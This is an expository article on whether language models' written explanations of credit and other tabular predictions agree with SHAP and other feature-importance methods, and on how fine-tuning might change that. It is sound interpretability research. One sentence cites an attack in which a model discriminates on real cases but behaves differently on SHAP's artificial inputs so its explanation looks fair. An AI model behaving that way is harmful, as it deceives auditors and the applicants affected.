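# Does fine-tuning make language-model explanations agree with SHAP and other feature-importance methods?

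## How explanations, SHAP values and fine-tuning are compared

Large language models can make predictions from structured data, such as the fields of a loan form, and write out reasons for those predictions. A self-explanation is the written answer a model gives when asked which inputs led to its prediction. Other methods don't rely on the model's written reasons. They alter the inputs or trace the computation to score how much each input contributed to the output, and a set of these scores is called an attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the best-known attribution method. A self-explanation and a SHAP attribution of the same prediction often differ. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, could in principle bring them closer.

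In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used public records from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender, to prompt three language models for the probability that a borrower would repay in full and a brief explanation. Suppose a model answers 0.80 and writes that the applicant has a high income and manageable debts. SHAP gives a number for every feature of the same application, which might be +0.12 for income, −0.03 for the interest rate and almost nothing for debt. The explanation and the SHAP values then disagree about debt. One of them may be wrong about the model, or they may measure slightly different things.

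### Turning a table row into text

A language model takes text as input, so a researcher has to write the row out as text, which is called serialization. AlMarri and colleagues put each feature on its own line as a name, a colon and a value. Others write sentences, and *Transfer Learning of Tabular Data by Finetuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Age is 25. Sex is male." In *TabLLM* (2022), an early system of this kind, the full input is the serialized row and a prompt that describes the task. The model also replies in text, which the researcher has to map to a class or a number. SHAP explains a numerical output, which is one reason to ask the model for a probability.

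Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a single table feature usually spans several. Deleting one token from "Age: 50" leaves a broken prompt, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to age. *TabSHAP* (2026), an attribution method for language models applied to tables, therefore hides the whole feature and compares the model's output probabilities before and after. Ordinary text has no columns, so the units to hide are words or tokens, and a long article has hundreds of them.

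### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's credit is the average rise in profit when that person joins. In a prediction, the features take the place of the employees and the model's output takes the place of the profit. For feature *i*, the value is

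$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore averages the change in the model's output when feature *i* becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known.

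With only two features, income and debt ratio, the sum is short. Suppose the model gives a repayment probability of 0.50 with neither feature, 0.70 with income alone, 0.40 with the debt ratio alone and 0.80 with both.

| Order in which features become known | Change from income | Change from debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt ratio | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10 |
| Debt ratio, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = +0.40 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
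| Average (SHAP value) | +0.30 | 0.00 |

Income gets 0.30 and the debt ratio gets 0.00. These add up to 0.30, the difference between the starting output of 0.50 and the final output of 0.80. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they prove that only Shapley values satisfy it together with missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The debt ratio gets zero even though the model used it, because it raised the output in one order and lowered it by the same amount in the other.

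The example assumed that the model can give an output "with income alone". Most models need a value in every field, so the researcher has to fill in the hidden ones. Chen and colleagues distinguish several ways to do this. The researcher can insert a fixed baseline value, average over values from other rows without regard to the visible features (marginal Shapley values), or average only over values that fit the visible features (conditional Shapley values). The choice matters when features are correlated. Conditional values spread credit across related features, including some that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that had no access to body mass index. Conditional values still gave that index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure.

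The other difficulty is the amount of computation. The 21 features in the LendingClub data form more than two million subsets. Permutation methods avoid most of that work by sampling a few orderings of the features, adding the features one at a time and averaging the changes in the prediction. AlMarri and colleagues used four orderings and filled in hidden features from five background rows. This took about 440 calls to the language model per application, or about 110,000 for the 250 applications they explained. Sampling the orderings adds noise to the estimates, and four is a small sample.

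Shapley values can be computed without the noise for tree models, which combine many decision trees and often serve as the reference on tabular data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explainable AI for Trees* how to use the branches of the trees to compute exact values in polynomial time, a method now known as TreeSHAP. Its path-dependent version handles a hidden feature by following both branches in proportion to the training rows that went each way, while its interventional version substitutes values from a reference dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that the two versions give different scores whenever features are correlated. If a researcher handles hidden features one way for the tree model and another way for the language model, some of the disagreement between their scores will come from that difference.

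LIME creates variants of one case, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores. Gradient methods measure how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in each input, and they need access to the model's internals. Word erasure removes or masks chosen words and records whether the prediction changes. Unlike SHAP, it doesn't average over orderings of the inputs.

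### Four comparisons

Studies that report whether explanations "agree with SHAP" may be comparing quite different pairs of things.

A researcher can compare a self-explanation with feature attributions computed for the model that wrote it. Because both concern the same model, this is the comparison that helps show whether the model describes itself correctly. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four language models whether each feature would have a positive, neutral or negative effect, and checked the answers against the trend in each model's own SHAP values.

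Researchers can also compare a language model's self-explanation, or its general statement about which features matter, with the attributions of a tree model. *LLM-Select* (2024) compared importance scores stated by language models with SHAP values from XGBoost, a widely used tree model. A good match indicates that the language model has learned which features tend to predict the outcome, but it isn't evidence of how the language model reaches its own predictions, because XGBoost is a different model.

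Researchers can compare the language model's attributions with the tree model's, without using self-explanations. AlMarri and colleagues do this too, with LightGBM as the tree model. The comparison shows whether the two models depend on the same features.

Finally, self-explanations can be compared with human annotations. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had language models pick out the words that supported their answers and compared them with the words human annotators picked. The match was moderate on English movie reviews and weak on claims about climate change.

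A high score on one comparison does not guarantee a high score on the others. The table below ranks four features for an invented loan model, with 1 as the most important.

| Feature | Self-explanation | Language model's SHAP | Tree model's SHAP | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Debt ratio | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Loan term | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Home ownership | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

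The language model's output depends most on home ownership, but its self-explanation ranks home ownership last. The self-explanation still matches the tree model exactly and the loan officer closely. This could easily happen in practice, because a language model has trained on a lot of text about lending and can repeat which factors usually matter, regardless of what determines its own output. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues similarly suspect that self-explanations follow associations with the feature names. An accurate self-explanation from this model would put home ownership first, which would make it agree better with the model's own SHAP values and worse with both the tree model and the loan officer.

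Real loan data show a similar split. On 12 numerical features, the directions that Gemma-2-9B stated matched its own SHAP trends on eight, but its SHAP signs matched LightGBM's on only six, the number expected by chance. Qwen-2.5-7B's SHAP signs matched LightGBM's on nine features, but its stated directions matched its own SHAP trends on only three or four, depending on the prompt, which is about the chance rate with three possible answers. These are small open models from 2024, and 12 features make a small sample. Nine or more sign matches would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers asked about each feature by name, without showing the model an applicant, so the answers describe a general tendency and not the reasons for one decision.

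### Measures of agreement

Raw scores from different methods rarely share a scale. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 of them considered such scores not directly comparable. The data scientists instead looked at whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. The usual measures of agreement use these same criteria.

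Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how consistently two rankings put pairs of features in the same order. It is the number of pairs ordered alike minus the number ordered differently, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to +1. In the invented case, the self-explanation and the language model's SHAP values order three of the six pairs alike and three differently, so τ is 0. The self-explanation has a τ of 1 with the tree model and 0.67 with the loan officer, who orders one pair differently.

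Spearman's rank correlation works from the distance *d* between a feature's two ranks. For *n* features without ties it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's correlation squares the distances between ranks, so one large displacement lowers it more than several small ones. Home ownership sits three places apart in the self-explanation and the language model's SHAP ranking, and the correlation is −0.2, where Kendall's τ was 0. With the loan officer, the correlation is 0.8. The differences between the two measures don't mean much with four features, but they show why a τ from one study and a Spearman correlation from another are not interchangeable.

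Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* most important features that two rankings have in common. The top two features are income and the debt ratio in the self-explanation, and home ownership and income in the language model's SHAP values, so the overlap is one half. The loan officer's top two are the same as the self-explanation's but in the opposite order. Order doesn't count, so that overlap is 1.

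Sign agreement measures whether a feature pushes the prediction in the same direction in both accounts. Krishna and colleagues count only features in the top *k* of both accounts, so a feature in only one of the two lists lowers the score. AlMarri and colleagues compare signs across all the numerical features, regardless of importance. Percentages from the two papers cannot be compared without accounting for this difference.

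Top-*k* overlap can look high simply because *k* is close to the total number of features. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on a criminal-justice dataset with only seven. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so the overlap could not fall below 0.6. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP and LIME on the same credit model, which had 17 input columns, and found eight of the top ten in common. Random lists would share about six. Kendall's τ for the order of the eight common features was only 0.43, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few features, and SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. If two attribution methods disagree this much, a self-explanation that matches one of them will probably not match the other.

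A SHAP value belongs to one prediction, but studies often average its absolute size over many rows to rank features for the whole dataset. Averaging this way discards the sign and hides applicants for whom an unusual feature was decisive. Pratama and Tseng found that the SHAP value for income had its more common sign in only 53% of the applications they explained. An explanation of one applicant's result should therefore be compared with that applicant's SHAP values, and a general statement about income with the overall pattern.

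For text, human annotators mostly mark words without ranking them. Brandl and Eberle use Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two selections agree beyond chance. How high a model can score depends on how well the annotators agree with each other. On the climate claims, the three annotators averaged only 0.36 with each other, and the language models reached 0.12 to 0.24 against the human annotations.

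### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can agree with a feature-importance method when both are wrong about the model. Most readers of an explanation want to know whether it is true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

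Jacovi and Goldberg argue for separating plausibility from faithfulness partly because people can judge only plausibility. Someone who finds an explanation sensible has compared it with their own idea of how the task should be done. They can't compare it with the model's process, because if they understood that process, they would not need the explanation. Human ratings and annotations therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction of reoffending and takes the attached explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since nothing in it would make the judge doubt it.

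They also object to tests of faithfulness that rely on correct labels, because explanations of wrong predictions matter too. For the movie reviews and news articles, Brandl and Eberle asked for supporting words only when the model had classified the text correctly. This makes the comparison with human annotators cleaner, but the results don't show how the models explain their mistakes.

Erasure tests check an explanation without human judges by hiding words in the input. Hiding the words marked as important should change the prediction, while hiding those marked as irrelevant should not. The flip rate is the share of cases in which hiding the important words changes the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption they do not endorse. They also argue that any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere,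 so instead of all-or-nothing verdicts, they would prefer that researchers measure how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task or kind of input.

Agreement with human annotations is evidence that an explanation is plausible, while agreement with the model's own attributions is evidence that it is faithful, to the extent that those attributions are accurate. Agreement with a tree model doesn't fit either category well. It shows some knowledge of the data, which a lender may value, but it doesn't explain to an applicant why the language model turned them down.

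### Training on labels and training on explanations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example inputs and the outputs it should produce, adjusting its weights to make those outputs more probable. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does this with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a width (rank) of 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

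In label fine-tuning, the training examples contain inputs and correct answers but no explanations. In *TabLLM*, each example consists of a serialized row, the task prompt and the correct class. For loans, the training data would be thousands of applications marked as repaid or defaulted.

Such training can still change the agreement between self-explanations and SHAP values, because it changes what the predictions depend on. If the invented loan model learned from the labels to rely on income and debt and to give little weight to home ownership, its SHAP ranking would come to match its self-explanation, even if the self-explanation stayed the same. Agreement would rise although the model had learned nothing about describing itself. Agreement can also fall, because a model whose self-explanation was accurate before training may learn a new pattern from the labels and keep giving the old reasons.

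Label fine-tuning can also affect the tests. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) links difficulties in measuring faithfulness to low accuracy and to collapsed predictions, where a model gives nearly every input the same label. Hiding words rarely flips such a model's prediction, whichever words its explanation names. After fine-tuning makes its predictions depend on the text, the flip rate can rise even if the explanations are no better.

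Explanation fine-tuning trains a language model on examples that include explanations chosen to match an attribution or a known cause. An example might pair a loan application with the statement that home ownership counted most, because the SHAP values for that application ranked it first. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, can be used for the same purpose. Explanations based on the language model's own SHAP values train it to describe itself, while those based on a tree model's attributions train it to describe the tree model. The language model's self-explanations could then match the tree model's attributions very well while its own predictions depend on something else. Even the language model's own SHAP values go out of date because training changes its weights, so the researcher has to compute them again afterwards.

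A complete experiment on the loan data would hold back some applications from training. It would record the language model's self-explanations and SHAP values on those applications before and after fine-tuning, and compare the self-explanations with both the model's own SHAP values and a tree model's. It would also report how much the self-explanations and the language model's SHAP values each changed, so that readers would not mistake a change in the explanations for a change in the predictions. No published study appears to have done all of this on one dataset.

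## What SHAP values can and cannot show about a model's reasons

Researchers who compare self-explanations with SHAP values usually count an explanation as correct if it names the features with the largest values. This makes sense only if a feature's SHAP value shows how much the model relied on that feature, and several proofs establish that it sometimes doesn't. Most of the proofs and tests concern small classifiers, tree models and ordinary neural networks, but they matter for language models too, because the Shapley value depends only on which inputs produce which outputs.

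### Interactions between features

In the two-feature loan example, the debt ratio lowered the repayment probability on its own but raised it when income was also included. These effects cancelled out, giving the debt ratio a SHAP value of 0.00. Suppose the language model writes that the debt ratio counted in the applicant's favour, given their income. That explanation is true of the model in the example, but a comparison with SHAP would mark it wrong because it cites a feature whose SHAP value is zero.

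The debt ratio scores zero because the Shapley value splits the interaction between the two features equally. Income alone adds 0.20 to the starting probability of 0.50 and the debt ratio alone subtracts 0.10, so without an interaction the two together would give 0.60. The actual output is 0.80, so the interaction adds another 0.20. Each feature gets half of that, which gives income 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and the debt ratio −0.10 + 0.10 = 0. A single score per feature doesn't show how much of it came from the interaction, but a researcher could report what the scores leave out using the Shapley residuals discussed in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023).

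SHAP values have a related problem when a model multiplies its inputs, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) prove in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. If the features are independent and each averages zero, hiding any of them makes the expected product zero. All *d* features therefore get the same score, the output divided by *d*, whatever their values. For example, if two features are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to the larger feature changes the output to only 1.01, while adding 0.1 to the smaller one doubles it. Equal scores are defensible as a measure of what happens when a feature is missing, but they don't help someone decide which value to change.

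### Correlated features

Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal in the data. One model outputs *x*₁ and another outputs (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, so their predictions are identical on every real row. For a row where both features equal 1, with a baseline of 0, the interventional (marginal) SHAP values for *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 and 0 in the first model, and 0.5 each in the second.

| Model | SHAP value of *x*₁ | SHAP value of *x*₂ |
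|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 0 |
| (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both sets of scores are correct, since the first model ignores *x*₂. But suppose the first is a tree model, the second is a language model, and both use a third feature with a SHAP value of 0.6. That feature ranks second in the tree model and first in the language model, although the two models make the same predictions. A self-explanation that describes the language model perfectly would therefore differ from the tree model's SHAP values on which feature is most important. Loan data contain near-duplicate features, such as a loan's grade and sub-grade.

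*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders, which is known as the Rashomon property. A faithful ranking matches the model it describes, a stable one stays the same across equally good models, and a complete one orders every pair of features. When two models rank a pair in opposite orders, a complete ranking must either change between them and be unstable, or stay the same and be unfaithful to one. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument. For gradient-boosted trees, such as LightGBM and XGBoost, the paper also derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of features with correlation ρ. The ratio is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9, although the paper gives a corrected formula that fits its experiments better. Which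 of two highly correlated features a tree model ranks higher may therefore depend on chance in training, and a language model could match one training run of LightGBM but not the next.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP can give a feature different scores in two trees that compute the same function. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) presents such a pair, in which the method ranks the features differently. In another pair, from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), the same feature has a positive score in one tree and a negative score in the other. The scores differ because the order of the splits determines which training rows the method uses to weight the branches. For example, the rows at a split on *x*₂ reflect the value of *x*₁ only if the tree has already split on *x*₁. Interventional values are the same for both trees, so they make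 the better reference for comparison with a language model. The choice also matters in lending, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision, and those factors shouldn't depend on the order of a tree's splits.

### Interventional and conditional values

In the example with two equal features, knowing either feature reveals the other. Conditional SHAP values therefore give both models the same scores, (1/2, 1/2), if the average output is 0. These scores no longer show that the first model ignores *x*₂.

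Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither interventional nor conditional SHAP values are the right choice in general. Interventional values are "true to the model" because they credit only features that the model uses, while conditional values are "true to the data" and spread credit over related features. The two are the same when the features are independent.

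They tested the distinction on two problems. The first used LendingClub loans and a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with the average for all applicants. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the change that the test measures.

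Conditional values did better on the second problem. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped. Interventional values did about as well once the researchers switched to an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the preparatory calculations for the conditional values took six hours.

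A self-explanation is supposed to describe the model, so interventional values are the more suitable standard. But computing them means filling in features independently, which produces inputs that never occur, such as a loan whose monthly payment doesn't fit its amount and term. The model has learned little about such cases, but its outputs on them still affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of value a catch-22. They cite an attack in which a model discriminates on real cases but behaves differently on the artificial ones SHAP generates, so the explanation looks fair.

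Researchers still disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management because interventional values rely on artificial inputs. One compromise keeps the interventional calculation but fills in only realistic combinations of feature values. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* describes another, which groups strongly dependent features and scores each group as a unit. In the example with two equal features, the group gets a score of 1 in both models, so the comparison no longer depends on which of the two columns a model uses. A researcher comparing a language model with a tree model would usually want this.

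Interventional SHAP values are true to the model only in the sense that they reflect how its output depends on its inputs. Two models with the same output for every possible input have the same interventional values, even if they compute that output in different ways. SHAP can therefore test a statement about which inputs affect the answer, but not a description of intermediate reasoning, such as a claim that the model first estimated the applicant's spare income and then compared it with the loan payment.

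### Importance and the effect of a change

A feature can have a positive SHAP value even when increasing the feature would lower the model's output. People often assume that an increase would raise it. Kumar and colleagues give a counterexample with a single-feature model, 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At *x* = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the SHAP value is +2. But 2 is the model's maximum output, so any increase in *x* would lower it.

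Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires continuous features, a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of moderate size are.

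The proof is easiest to follow with one feature, where completeness makes the score equal to the output at *x* minus the average output. Changing the model's outputs far from *x* can move the average, and so the score, to any value without affecting the model's behaviour near *x*. A model whose output rises at *x* can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls there. The score alone can't distinguish them, and in the worst case a test based on it has true positive and true negative rates that add up to at most 1, no better than random guessing.

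Worst cases might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined averages. For models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution and under a mild condition on the baseline, the score at *x* = 1 and the slope differ in sign for between a quarter and half of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether the scores showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than SHAP on images.

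These questions concerned small changes, mostly within 10% of a feature's range. A Shapley value is defined as a feature's share of the gap between the model's output for one case and its average output, and the theorem doesn't contradict that. It does undermine using the sign of one applicant's SHAP value to check a statement such as "a higher income would have helped". This objection applies less to the comparison by AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, because they used the trend in SHAP values across many applicants.

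Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing features directly by changing a feature, running the model again and looking at the result. In their example with ten features, a guarantee of detecting any output change above 1% with over 90% reliability takes about 20,000 runs, but their own experiments established the true answer with only 20 variants per feature. For the 21 LendingClub features, that would be 420 runs per application, slightly fewer than the 440 or so that AlMarri and colleagues used to estimate SHAP values.

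### Features that guarantee a prediction

Another line of criticism compares SHAP values with logical explanations. Under the logical definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates the conflict between the two approaches with a very small model.

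| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, feature 1 alone determines the output, because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. Its SHAP value is still 0. The output averages 0.75 over all four rows. Feature 1 raises that average to 1 if it is considered first and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if it is considered second, and the two changes cancel, as they did for the debt ratio. Feature 2 gets a SHAP value of 0.25. A self-explanation that gave feature 1 as the reason would be right, but it would be counted as wrong if scored against SHAP.

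In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that such failures can occur in classifiers with yes-or-no features, assuming that every input is equally likely. For every odd number of features from three upwards, there are classifiers in which a relevant feature scores zero. For every number from four upwards, there are classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. The proofs don't show that these failures are common. For five features, they guarantee at least 14 classifiers in which a relevant feature scores zero, out of about 4.3 billion possible classifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds loose, and the true number may be far higher.

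Critics could also object that the examples are artificial, but *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) extends the results to models with numerical outputs, including smooth ones whose output can't jump after a small change in the input. A stronger defence of SHAP is that feature 2 in the table does affect the average output when feature 1 is hidden, and SHAP averages over such situations, so the two definitions measure different things. Anyone who accepts this defence, though, must also accept that a SHAP value of zero doesn't mean the feature was unimportant to the prediction.

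The critics don't want to abandon Shapley values. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, blame the payoff that SHAP divides, which is the expected output when only some features are visible. They replace it with one based on whether the visible features guarantee the prediction. If the payoff were 1 when they do and 0 otherwise, feature 1 in the table would get all the credit. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) also suggests other Shapley-based measures to avoid SHAP's theoretical drawbacks. Applying these ideas to a language model would be difficult because a guarantee must hold for every possible value of the other features, and a researcher can only try a sample of them.

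### Disagreement between attribution methods

Checking SHAP against another feature-importance method may not resolve doubts about its results, because the methods can disagree with each other. Krishna and colleagues compared SHAP, LIME and four gradient-based methods. On a neural network trained on criminal-justice records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several of the defendants. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

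The methods agreed less on text. Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network for language, to sort news sentences by topic, and compared the 11 most important words under each method. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same position in both lists. SHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME. Noise is unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers ran the sampling methods until the scores settled or used far more samples than usual. Some disagreement is expected, since a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, while SHAP describes how a prediction differs from an average. But if a study reports that self-explanations agree with just one of these methods, the result may depend on which method was used.

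Data scientists have no settled way of choosing between explanation methods that disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had encountered such disagreements in their work. In a separate survey, 86% of the responses about how to resolve them relied on arbitrary rules, such as using a favourite method, or gave no solution.

Training can also reduce disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes their agreement part of the training objective, so a developer can adjust how much they disagree. The paper leaves open whether the resulting explanations are truer. After such training, agreement between two methods is no longer independent evidence that either is right, and the same is true when a language model trained to match SHAP agrees with it.

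### Tokens, masked prompts and sampling error

A researcher applying SHAP to a language model first has to decide what counts as a feature. Krishna and colleagues' results on images suggest how much this choice can matter. SHAP and LIME had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of a picture, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001. The two pairs also used different methods, so the choice of feature may not explain the whole gap.

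SHAP scores can depend on how the input is divided into units. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant copy of one feature can change the scores of all the features. Suppose the loan prompt mentions the debt ratio twice, and the model's output is the same whether it sees one mention or both. With the numbers from the two-feature example, income's score rises from 0.30 to 0.33, and each mention of the debt ratio gets about −0.017. If the researcher hides both mentions together, the debt ratio's score returns to 0.00. Adding up the scores of separate tokens therefore doesn't, in general, give the score of the whole feature. When a self-explanation refers to "the debt ratio", the whole feature is the sensible unit to score.

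Hiding a feature also changes the prompt in ways that are less obvious in a table. If the researcher deletes the income line, the model may lower its estimate because the application looks incomplete, and that change becomes part of income's score. Substituting another applicant's income keeps the format intact but brings back the unrealistic combinations of features. Neither method is clearly better, and running both would show whether the feature ranking depends on which one is used.

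Sampling error is more serious for language models because each run takes a lot of compute. AlMarri and colleagues used four independently drawn orderings. In the two-feature example, the debt ratio's contribution is +0.10 or −0.10 in each ordering, with equal chances, so an estimate from four orderings would equal the true value of zero only 37.5% of the time. Otherwise it would be ±0.05 or ±0.10. Pairing each ordering with its reverse would remove the error in this case, though not for larger sets of features. The rows used to fill in hidden values also add error. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, the mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of these rows. Going from five rows to 500 would therefore cut the typical error to a tenth, but would take a hundred times as much compute.

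Low agreement between SHAP and a self-explanation can come from a poor explanation or from noise in the SHAP estimates. To help tell which, researchers can estimate the SHAP values twice, with different feature orderings and background rows, and measure how well the two results agree. If the two SHAP rankings have a Kendall's τ of only 0.6, a τ of 0.5 between SHAP and a self-explanation is a good result.

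### What agreement with SHAP is good for

SHAP values are more useful for exposing an omission from a model's explanation than for refuting a reason the model states. An interventional method assigns no credit to a feature that has no effect on the output, as long as the model always answers the same prompt the same way. In the earlier invented example, home ownership had the largest SHAP value in the language model but came last in its self-explanation. If that value stays large when the researcher repeats the estimate, home ownership affects the output for some inputs. The researcher can then change only home ownership in the applicant's own form to check that the effect isn't limited to artificial cases.

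When an explanation names a feature with a SHAP value near zero, the researcher should look at the individual changes before they are averaged. For the debt ratio, these were +0.10 and −0.10, which supports the explanation. If every change is close to zero, the feature made almost no difference in any of the inputs tried, and the explanation is probably wrong.

Agreement with SHAP can also help to track one model through fine-tuning, if the units, the background rows and the number of orderings stay the same. Even then, training could shift the model's reliance from one of two features with identical values to both, which would change its SHAP ranking without changing any prediction on real data. Scoring such features as a group prevents this shift from being mistaken for a change in how well the model explains itself.

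## Comparisons of explanations and SHAP values without fine-tuning

To judge whether fine-tuning brings self-explanations closer to SHAP values, researchers need to know how far apart they are beforehand. The most direct measurements come from two studies of financial data, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri and colleagues, October 2025) and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, December 2025). Both studies tested language models zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompts, and without fine-tuning.

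### Stated directions and SHAP trends

The December study used three tabular datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. They covered bankruptcies among 7,027 Polish companies, repayment of 79,206 LendingClub loans, and licence renewals among 23,001 finance workers in Hong Kong. The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.2-3B.

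To get predictions, the researchers listed the features of one row in a prompt and asked only for a probability. To get explanations, they named a single feature in a separate prompt and asked whether its impact on the classification would be positive, neutral or negative. In another version of this prompt, they also asked for a brief explanation of the answer, which they call a rationale.

They then estimated SHAP values for 250 rows of each table, using four orderings and five background points, as in the October study. To get one direction per feature, they calculated the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values across the rows. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as positive, one below −0.1 as negative and anything in between as neutral. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the direction calculated from the model's own SHAP values.

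The table shows how many numerical features each model got right, without a rationale and then with one.

| Model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loans (12) | Licences (15) | All 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 → 13 | 8 → 8 | 5 → 6 | 23 → 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7 → 6 | 5 → 7 | 9 → 8 | 21 → 21 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 7 → 4 | 3 → 7 | 4 → 5 | 14 → 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 → 6 | 4 → 3 | 4 → 5 | 11 → 14 |

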